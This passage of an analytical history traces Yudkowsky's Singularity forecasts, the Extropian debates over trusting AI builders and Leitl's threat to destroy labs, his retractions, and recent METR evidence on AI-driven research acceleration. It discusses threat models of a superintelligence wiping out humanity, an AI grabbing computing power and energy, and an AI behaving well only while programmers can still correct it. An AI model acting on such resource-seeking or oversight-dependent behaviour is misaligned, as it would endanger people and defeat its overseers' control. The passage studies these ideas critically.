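Andrew Lias made a more careful criticism that October. He believed that an explosion of intelligence was becoming a real possibility, but he thought it "rather foolish" to assert that it would happen before a given time. It might come in 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow. Science fiction writers had expected moon colonies by 2000 and had failed to foresee small computers, so forecasts could go wrong in both directions. He added that AI researchers had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with overconfident estimates, and that many outsiders now considered the whole venture a joke.

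Eugene Leitl backed this up with an essay from the community around Lisp, a programming language popular in AI. According to the essay, early promoters of commercial AI raised expectations too high, and when the products disappointed, some people blamed the companies that sold Lisp. But Leitl thought Lias was too harsh about forecasting, since one can still assign probabilities. His own probabilities for the Singularity peaked slightly after 2020, and he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2050.

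Lias admitted that he would be surprised too, but he objected to staking a reputation on the guess in public. Evangelicals who name a date for the Rapture look foolish when the date passes. He feared that the same would happen to people trying to warn the world about the Singularity, and that nobody would then listen to them when it mattered most.

In October 2001 Yudkowsky described his forecast for the Singularity as a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5 per cent at 2005 and 2020, as long as nothing like a nuclear war intervened. The next day he wrote that 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum", and that he would extend this to 2025 if nobody made an organised effort. He called projecting a Singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth any planning. Leitl had joked that anyone who picks 2040 or 2050 can escape embarrassment by retreating to a home for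 the elderly. Yudkowsky accepted that he might be wrong ("If I'm wrong, I'm wrong") and replied that fear of embarrassment was a poor foundation for strategy.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving a forecast people could check. Lias's worry about reputation is a reason to keep quiet about a date, but it does not show that the date is wrong. Still, fifteen years is a very narrow range for a technology that nobody knew how to build, and this had practical consequences. If 2050 is not worth planning for, neither is anything that takes decades to pay off, such as training a new generation of researchers.

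### The demand for running code

The day after Yudkowsky released "Creating Friendly AI", *Wired* published an article about him, *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001). McCullagh had asked academics for comment and found little interest. One well-known researcher, whom he did not name, replied, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said he was not at all concerned about whether AI would be friendly. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system was such an enormous challenge that friendliness would be "relatively easy to solve".

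Halevy may have been right about the first problem, but the second could also be hard, and a team that finally solved the first might not want to stop and work on the second. The anonymous researcher's complaint is harder to dismiss, because Yudkowsky had told McCullagh that the Institute had "something that is pretty near the code level", which any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement. McCullagh also quoted an autobiographical essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that he could save the world because "I'm the only one who can make the effort."

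Yudkowsky (2001), *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, replied to McCullagh that the Institute told everyone it had no code and was begging for the money to write some. "How the devil do they think code gets written?" he asked. He would have preferred less about his life and more about his ideas, such as the idea that an AI should want to be friendly rather than have friendliness imposed on it. He also wrote that he was choosing the actions with the greatest available probability of success, and not necessarily acting because he thought success likely.

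This last point is a good answer to the charge of overconfidence, since it can be rational to attempt something unlikely to succeed when the alternatives are worse. But it does not explain why he thought he was the only person who could attempt it, or why he was so sure about the dates.

Some Extropians, including Leitl and Adrian Tymes, sided with the anonymous researcher. Tymes had offered many months earlier to help build Flare, the planned programming language, but Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for some notes, which never came. Tymes suggested publishing even incomplete notes, so that Yudkowsky and others could see what was missing. Yudkowsky replied that Flare needed at least one full-time person to run it and that he had been too busy writing "Friendly AI". A few days later, Gingell told Yudkowsky to "accomplish something that can speak for itself".

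Tymes's complaint seems more damaging than the one in *Wired*. He was the kind of volunteer that *The Plan to Singularity* had called for, and was willing to work before there was any money.

### Leitl's threat and the question of whom to trust

At the end of September 2000, Leitl told the list that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people running them. He also asked whether Leitl would still drop the bomb if researchers who understood enough to create an AI said that they had worked hard on making it friendly and that the chances were as good as they would ever be.

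Yudkowsky's case for trusting the builders rested on his prediction that one group would create one mind, which would create the Singularity. He argued that voting and laws make sense when people have to live together and make many decisions, but this would be a single decision about an engineering problem. More politics and more force would only reduce the chance of a good outcome. He thought scientists and engineers were mostly benevolent, and named several people outside his own project whose benevolence he would trust. Within an hour he corrected himself, saying that he trusted the builders' intentions, but the job also took competence, and he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about trusting that. All he could do was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first.

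Hanson linked this to what Yudkowsky had written a week earlier about the EarthWeb, an imagined network in which people, markets and software would make decisions together. Yudkowsky had distrusted it because it could make stupid mistakes, especially on emotional issues. Hanson called the combination the "Spock theory", after the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*. In this theory, scientists should run things and emotional people should be kept from having influence through markets. He accused Yudkowsky of wanting to impose on people a choice they would not make for themselves.

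Yudkowsky replied that he did not trust scientists to run anything, but that building a Friendly AI did not count as running something. He might trust a mature EarthWeb with one decision, just as he might trust a successful engineer with one AI. He expected about 80 per cent of AI scientists and 70 per cent of people on the street to have good intentions.

This clears him of thinking that scientists are morally superior, but his position is still not very reassuring. By his own figures, one AI scientist in five might lack good intentions, and the others might still be incompetent. Hanson's complaint about consent also still applies, because a machine that decides everyone's future affects people who had no say in building it, whether or not its builders go on to "run" anything. Even good intentions, in this circle, might not mean putting humanity first. McCullagh quoted an essay in which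 Yudkowsky wrote that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity".

Leitl argued that killing some researchers by mistake would be a smaller loss than letting them make a mistake that could kill everybody on Earth and on any inhabited planets for millions of light years around. Yudkowsky answered that after a mistaken attack, humanity could die in a nanotechnological disaster that the AI would have prevented. The attack would also be deliberate murder, he argued, and if Leitl could kill people over a technology he feared, so could everyone else. Opponents of genetically modified crops could bomb Monsanto's headquarters, and Yudkowsky could kill Leitl for slowing down AI.

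Leitl replied that crops could not end the world even in the worst case, so his rule did not cover them. It did cover anyone credibly developing "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything. He would want second, third and fourth opinions before acting, but he pointed out that waiting too long is also a decision. He did not exempt himself from attack. He later said that he wanted to use force only against the most dangerous lines of research, and only until humanity had passed its most vulnerable period. Samantha Atkins doubted that anyone could say when that period would end, and thought such a policy would itself be dangerous without popular support.

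Yudkowsky's argument about what would happen if everyone followed Leitl's rule seems the best one in the exchange. Leitl's threshold only works if people agree on which technologies cross it, and these two disagreed about which was worse. Leitl thought runaway AI was worse than grey goo, while Yudkowsky wanted AI quickly because he feared nanotechnology. Two sincere people following the rule could have ended up bombing each other's laboratories. But this is an argument against private violence, and Yudkowsky used it alongside a much broader claim that any system of coercion would make matters worse. That broader claim would also rule out lawful inspections or limits, which he came to support many years later.

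On 2 October Finney listed what Leitl had to assume about an AI that improved itself through uncontrolled evolution:

1. The process would produce an AI at all.
2. The AI would not hit a bottleneck as it improved itself.
3. The resulting superintelligence would want to wipe out humanity.
4. It would succeed.
5. This would be a bad thing.

Finney included the last item because he thought that replacing humanity with a far more conscious being "may not be entirely evil". He was mainly interested in the second. A more intelligent brain would also be more complex. If complexity grew faster than intelligence, each improved version would find it harder to see how to improve itself further, and the process would fizzle out.

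Finney gave no probabilities. If each of the first four assumptions had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the risk would be about 6 per cent. That is far too low to justify bombing a laboratory, but it is a large risk to ignore when everyone would die. Yudkowsky's own programme would also fail if either of the first two assumptions was false.

Yudkowsky answered calls for more caution by telling Leitl that the programmers would be able to observe the AI's goals for a long time before the final step. They would check whether it twisted their suggestions, how it handled ambiguous cases, and whether it stayed friendly through at least one unaided change in its own philosophy or design. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that an AI's behaviour under the programmers' correction is a good guide to how it will behave when they can no longer correct it.

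Leitl and Hanson eventually found that much of their disagreement depended on how fast AIs would grow. Leitl reasoned that if AIs grew slowly, it would make sense for them to return people's kindness, but if they grew fast, humans would be mere scaffolding. He recommended caution until someone knew which it would be. Hanson found it hard to argue against caution, but he expected AIs to grow slowly enough to learn to reciprocate.

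### How the forecasts fared

The target year of 2010 passed without a seed AI, as did 2020 and 2025, the last years of the ranges Yudkowsky gave in 2001. Lias was right to warn against fixed dates. Leitl's guess of a peak slightly after 2020 looks considerably better than Yudkowsky's, though the Singularity has not happened yet.

The design fared no better. Today's systems came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and nobody hand-built a codic cortex for them. The researcher who wanted running code was right not to believe in this particular project. Finney's objection to the cortex remains strictly untested, because it concerned an unintelligent component, and modern models take in a description of a program's purpose together with the code.

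The broader idea that AI could speed up its own development has held up much better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the "time horizons" of AI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original chart, the time horizons of leading models doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the 2026 update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is strong evidence against Billings's word "mythical", at least as a description of machines that can do advanced intellectual work.

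Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. This gives some support to Finney's emphasis on purpose. A computer can check whether code runs correctly, but judging whether a test is worth having requires knowing what it is for.

Finney had also doubted that an AI of ordinary human intelligence could contribute much to AI research, and this now looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to METR, capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contributions to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.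 Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Finney's bottleneck could still appear. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later. There is also a dispute about how well the time horizons describe ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

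Hanson's expectation of slow growth has held up in one respect, since AI has improved over many years and through many successive systems. It is much less certain that growth will stay slow, because some capabilities are improving exponentially. Yudkowsky's case for trusting the builders has held up less well, because it depended on one group creating one mind. Several companies now compete to build the most capable AI, and Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2000 that "we'd be doomed" if people had to trust a thousand teams to create a thousand AIs.

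## What Yudkowsky later withdrew and what he kept

Yudkowsky made his first retraction, a partial one, in the April 2001 revision of the Principles. He recalled a time when he "was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical" and expected such a mind to be kind and loving. He now rated the first belief "probably true" and the second "unknown", and explained only that the invention of Friendly AI had made things more complicated. He still thought a superintelligence would probably do what was right, but he no longer counted on it to care about people.

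### Benevolence becomes a design problem

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) told programmers that they would have to design an AI to be benevolent. He wrote that failure could do unlimited harm, and that no safeguard should depend on the AI being stupid or misinformed. He changed his politics much less. In the table of contents, he put minus signs next to regulation and "relinquishment" (giving up a technology). He later admitted, in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, that at this stage he had thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. At the time, he still wanted to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money.

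By May 2004 he had also changed the AI's purpose, which had been to discover what is right. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agree. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A fulfills his request but doesn't get him the diamond.

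The Principles had contained a cruder version of this idea. Yudkowsky had written that if superintelligences decided against humanity, humans who understood the issues would agree with them. In 2004 he added that the harder it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to people today, the less it should count as a reason to act. In his example, even an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now grasp, would not justify the AI in filling people's lives with it. He also wrote that the AI should shut down or call a programmer if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict. An incomprehensible argument for human extinction would presumably fail these tests.

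He had also changed his mind about which part of the problem was difficult. He now thought that choosing a good goal was only moderately hard, and that "the hard part" was designing a system that did not automatically wipe out the human species. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought it was easier to build an AI that would wipe out humanity, because someone could tinker with designs until one began to improve itself. Such tinkering is close to his own strategy before 2000, which he later described as trying anything that looked like it might work, preferably all at once.

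### The argument of 1997 and its flaw

Yudkowsky (2008) explained his change of mind in a series of posts that began on 15 September and ran into October. They first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, and later moved to LessWrong.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he traces the error to his admiration for intelligence. His parents had downplayed intelligence, and when he questioned Judaism as a child, they told him that he would understand with experience. He concluded that people who belittled intelligence did not understand it. When someone later objected that a superintelligence might not be moral, he thought they were belittling intelligence too. He reasoned that he had needed intelligence to construct his own ethics, so a greater intelligence would surely have better ethics. He now calls this a "happy death spiral", in which admiration for an idea leads a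 person to believe further good things about it, including false ones.

By 1997 he had turned the intuition into an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*:

1. Life may or may not have a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero and no choice is better than any other. This possibility therefore drops out of the calculation.
3. People should act as though life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is.
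4. Humans have failed to find the answer, so they need a superintelligence to find it.
5. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must mean one of two things. Either wiping out humanity is right, or nothing is right, in which case the objection has no force.

Step 2 is arithmetically sound. If *p* is the probability that life has a meaning, the advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one is *p* times the difference in value between the two if life has a meaning. If life has no meaning, both choices have the same value, so that possibility cancels out. Yudkowsky later noticed that it would also cancel out if every outcome in that case were worth 100.

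The mistake is that the two possibilities do not cover everything. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that whatever is right must also compel any mind that works it out. But survival could matter enormously to human beings even if no argument would make a machine care about it. Building the machine could then be a catastrophe, which would not cancel out of the calculation. If this omitted possibility has a 20 per cent chance of being true, it can add as much as a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies.

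Yudkowsky thinks he could have found the gap if he had examined his own position as harshly as other people's. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he recalls refusing to define intelligence because AI researchers kept defining it as something easy, building that, and declaring success. He still considers the complaint fair, but it gave him an excuse to draw firm conclusions from vague concepts.

These admissions help the critics who thought belief in the Singularity came from longing. In 2002 Yudkowsky had told James Hughes to show that the technical reasons for the belief were insufficient before looking for other causes of it. By 2008 he agreed that his reasons for expecting a moral superintelligence had been insufficient, and that he had expected one partly out of enthusiasm. He described this as enthusiasm for intelligence and technology, though, not as anything inherited from religion.

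### How he says he found the mistake

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could ignore them on his own premises, since nobody's preferences would count in a meaningless world. But they would have a motive to back a rival project, and he had been proud of a theory that gave nobody a reason to fight over the Singularity. He also thought that Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute, would probably prefer not to die. He began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality, and for the first time had to think about morality as an engineer.

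*My Naturalistic Awakening* traces the decisive step to a science fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished. He had been treating natural selection and human intelligence as opposites because only intelligence can look ahead. For the story, he invented a physical effect that brings about a certain outcome by constraining the events that lead up to it. The effect has no mind and does not evolve, but like intelligence and natural selection, it confines the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an "optimization process".

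The new concept mattered because the word "goal" had misled Yudkowsky by suggesting a person who can reflect on a goal and exchange it for a wiser one. A process that steers towards an outcome doesn't suggest such reflection, and it could steer towards paperclips as easily as towards human happiness. Yudkowsky then re-examined his old design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He does not explain why, but presumably an AI still looking for its purpose would keep collecting computing power and energy because it could use them whatever the purpose turned out to be.

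Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready", which was hard in a field that respected people who had code, or at least claimed they could write it. He had always argued that the risk of going ahead was worth taking, but he now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not make it any less likely to kill you.

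The beginning of this history is well documented, because Yudkowsky told the Extropians about default goals for an AI in September 2000. The end must have come by May 2004, when he published the new theory. The evidence for the sudden collapse in between is mainly his own memory, which he warns is unreliable about the order of events and even the year. One reader thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than he remembered.

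Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, saw a practical problem with stopping. He thought making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing both would probably lose the race and have little influence on the future. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness limited which designs were acceptable from the start and could not be added later as a separate module. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

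Nesov's point is a good answer to anyone tempted to cut corners, but it doesn't solve Legg's problem, because the other groups would carry on. Legg was right about the race, which large companies now lead. When he repeated that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to get there first, a reader calling himself pdf23ds replied, "then we're all doomed," and Yudkowsky eventually reached much the same conclusion.

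### His later answer to the cult charge

In December 2007, in *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, Yudkowsky gave a more careful answer than the flat denial he had given John Grigg in 2000. He argued that any group with an unusual goal, however good, drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep resisting, just as a house warms up in summer once the air conditioning is off. On this view, the useful question is how cultish a group is, and in which respects.

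He applied this to his own movement in *Cultish Countercultishness*. Singularitarianism was "obviously not a full-blown cult", he wrote, since it did not deprive anyone of sleep, but it could become one. He was particularly worried that people would assume that every nice thing must be true of a powerful AI. He had less patience with people who nervously asked him to reassure them that it was not a cult. They did not ask the same question about political rallies, so he suspected that they were afraid of looking odd. Any reassurance he gave would also sound like something a clever guru would say.

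Yudkowsky concedes a good deal in the essays, and his advice to look at particular behaviour is sensible. One obvious example is how leaders treat their critics. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* opens with allegations that Wikipedia's administrators were banning their critics. Yudkowsky had banned Richard Loosemore from SL4 the year before, but did not use that as an example.

Both essays belong to the Sequences, the series of posts on rationality that made LessWrong popular. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), several interviewees remark that the Sequences create the raw material for a cult. The article argues that Yudkowsky does not want to run one, describing him as uninvolved in building the community, surrounded by people who disagree with him, and opposed to social isolation. It places more of the blame on readers who arrive looking for an authority they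 can trust. This fits his theory that cultishness needs no cult leader, but it suggests that his warnings did not protect everyone who read them.

### From nonsuppression to an enforced halt

Yudkowsky still opposed bans after he had given up most of the programme. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he traces this opposition to his childhood. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry, a joke that reappears in the Principles. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's defence of technological progress, and he grew up thinking of regulators as people who had always been wrong.

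He also makes an awkward admission about the argument for haste. Until 1997 or 1998 he had not noticed that the survival of intelligent life might be at risk. Then, in a debate about nanotechnology, other enthusiasts claimed that defence would be easy, some of them citing unassailable walls of diamond, and he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. Having realised that nanotechnology could end the world, he decided to develop AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive first. He had already been planning to do this, so the danger of nanotechnology, on which the Principles rely so heavily, only gave him another reason.

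In 2008 he still thought that technology enthusiasts were more or less right about the harm that regulation does. He had only lost his faith that science or private industry would do better. In a later Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he could not think of a law that would delay AI for long.

Yudkowsky publicly reversed himself in 2023. According to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he called in a *TIME* article for a total halt to the development of advanced AI and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an airstrike. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that countries must agree to prevent its construction and enforce the agreement.

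In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated the subject online with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all of whom he knew from the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who calls himself firmly pro-AI, reports that he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would call it a success if humanity survived, even if the policy started a conventional war. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers cannot see how today's language models work internally.

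More replied that ageing is killing everyone and that AI could help stop it. Yudkowsky had made the same argument against delay in the Principles. Yudkowsky now demanded perfect safety, but other speakers preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, or defences that limit the damage, such as vaccines against engineered diseases.

The treaty would address his old worry about rogue states, because the great powers would enforce it everywhere. It also extends the exception he had made for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But Yudkowsky had written that this exception did not cover development, because "to suppress their development is suicide". He had also denied that he could know better than the people developing a dangerous technology, but he now claims that he does, at least about superintelligence.

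In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky warned that as computers become more powerful, it takes less skill to build an AI that destroys humanity. If so, a limit on computing power that is strict enough today would be too loose in ten years, and governments would have to keep tightening it.

### What he kept

Several of the original beliefs survived all this:

- **Superintelligence is possible and would transform the world.** In 2008 he still thought of intelligence as the lever that moves everything else. He gave up only the wilder extras, such as his confidence that the speed of light would be no barrier to it.
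- **Self-improvement would be fast, if it happened at all.** In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he estimated that a processor core carries out about 10¹⁵ operations in sequence in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered even that range narrow, and thought his main argument would still hold if the process took two years. What had changed was the default result, which was now an unfriendly AI.
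- **The stakes are as high as they can be.** Around 2011 he described his long-term goals as the same as ever: he wanted intelligent life that began with humans to survive and flourish. He still thought self-improving AI was the best means.
- **One event will settle everything.** In 2000 he expected a single project to make a single decisive attempt. He now expects that any one of many projects could end the world, which is why he has so little use for safeguards that only usually work.

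### What the withdrawals show

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, used the early errors to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's forecasts special weight. He wrote most of the post after Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die soon. Garfinkel thought a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. In January 1999, for example, Yudkowsky predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive" and that somebody would reduce the Earth to grey goo.

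Yudkowsky had already answered criticism of this kind by telling readers to assume that anything from 2001 or earlier was by a different person who happened to have the same name. He called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". One of Garfinkel's critics similarly compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high school essay. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to prevent it, and describe themselves as the only person who can. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one.

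A researcher in AI safety objected that people who make big claims about a new subject will get some of them wrong, and that cautious people make fewer mistakes because they say less. The researcher thought Yudkowsky was valuable for showing others which ideas to take seriously, and that many of them now do. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original. But he thought people also need to know whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99 per cent, and that originality is no guide to this. Garfinkel conceded that he had cherry-picked his examples and had not properly supported his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky.

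Garfinkel seems right about the numbers. In 2008 a reader called Cormac asked Yudkowsky how much his past failures had reduced his confidence in his current thinking. That question still applies, even though Yudkowsky withdrew his reasons for optimism. The lesson he drew from his mistake was that nobody should build a superintelligence without knowing that it is safe. His own history supports this well, since he was clever and sincere and still spent years planning to build something that he later decided would have killed everyone. It gives much less support to near-certainty that everyone will die. For that he needs the further argument that safe designs are such a small fraction of possible designs that hitting one by luck would be like winning a lottery. How far that argument applies depends on how well developers can aim for a safe design, and his old mistakes are no evidence about that.

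A different criticism is that Yudkowsky only exchanged salvation for doom. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker treats Silicon Valley's hopes of a technological paradise and its fears of an AI apocalypse as parts of the same ideology. Becker thinks the threat does not exist and the paradise will never come. The continuity in Yudkowsky's case is obvious, since he still expects a sudden, total change and still belongs to a small group that saw it coming.

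Yudkowsky believed in both doom and salvation from the start. In 1999 he thought that nanotechnology threatened to destroy the world and that AI would save it. He later came to see AI as the threat, and he now hopes governments will save the world from it. This is less like a faith than the original programme was, because no higher being does the rescuing. His belief that AI will kill him and everyone he loves is also hard to explain as wishful thinking.

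A wish to be important might explain it better, and Yudkowsky was aware of that temptation. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes refusing to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because the thought was too flattering. But his best reply to Becker is the one he gave Hughes in 2002, that the technical arguments should be dealt with first. Becker needs evidence about AI to support his claim that the threat does not exist.
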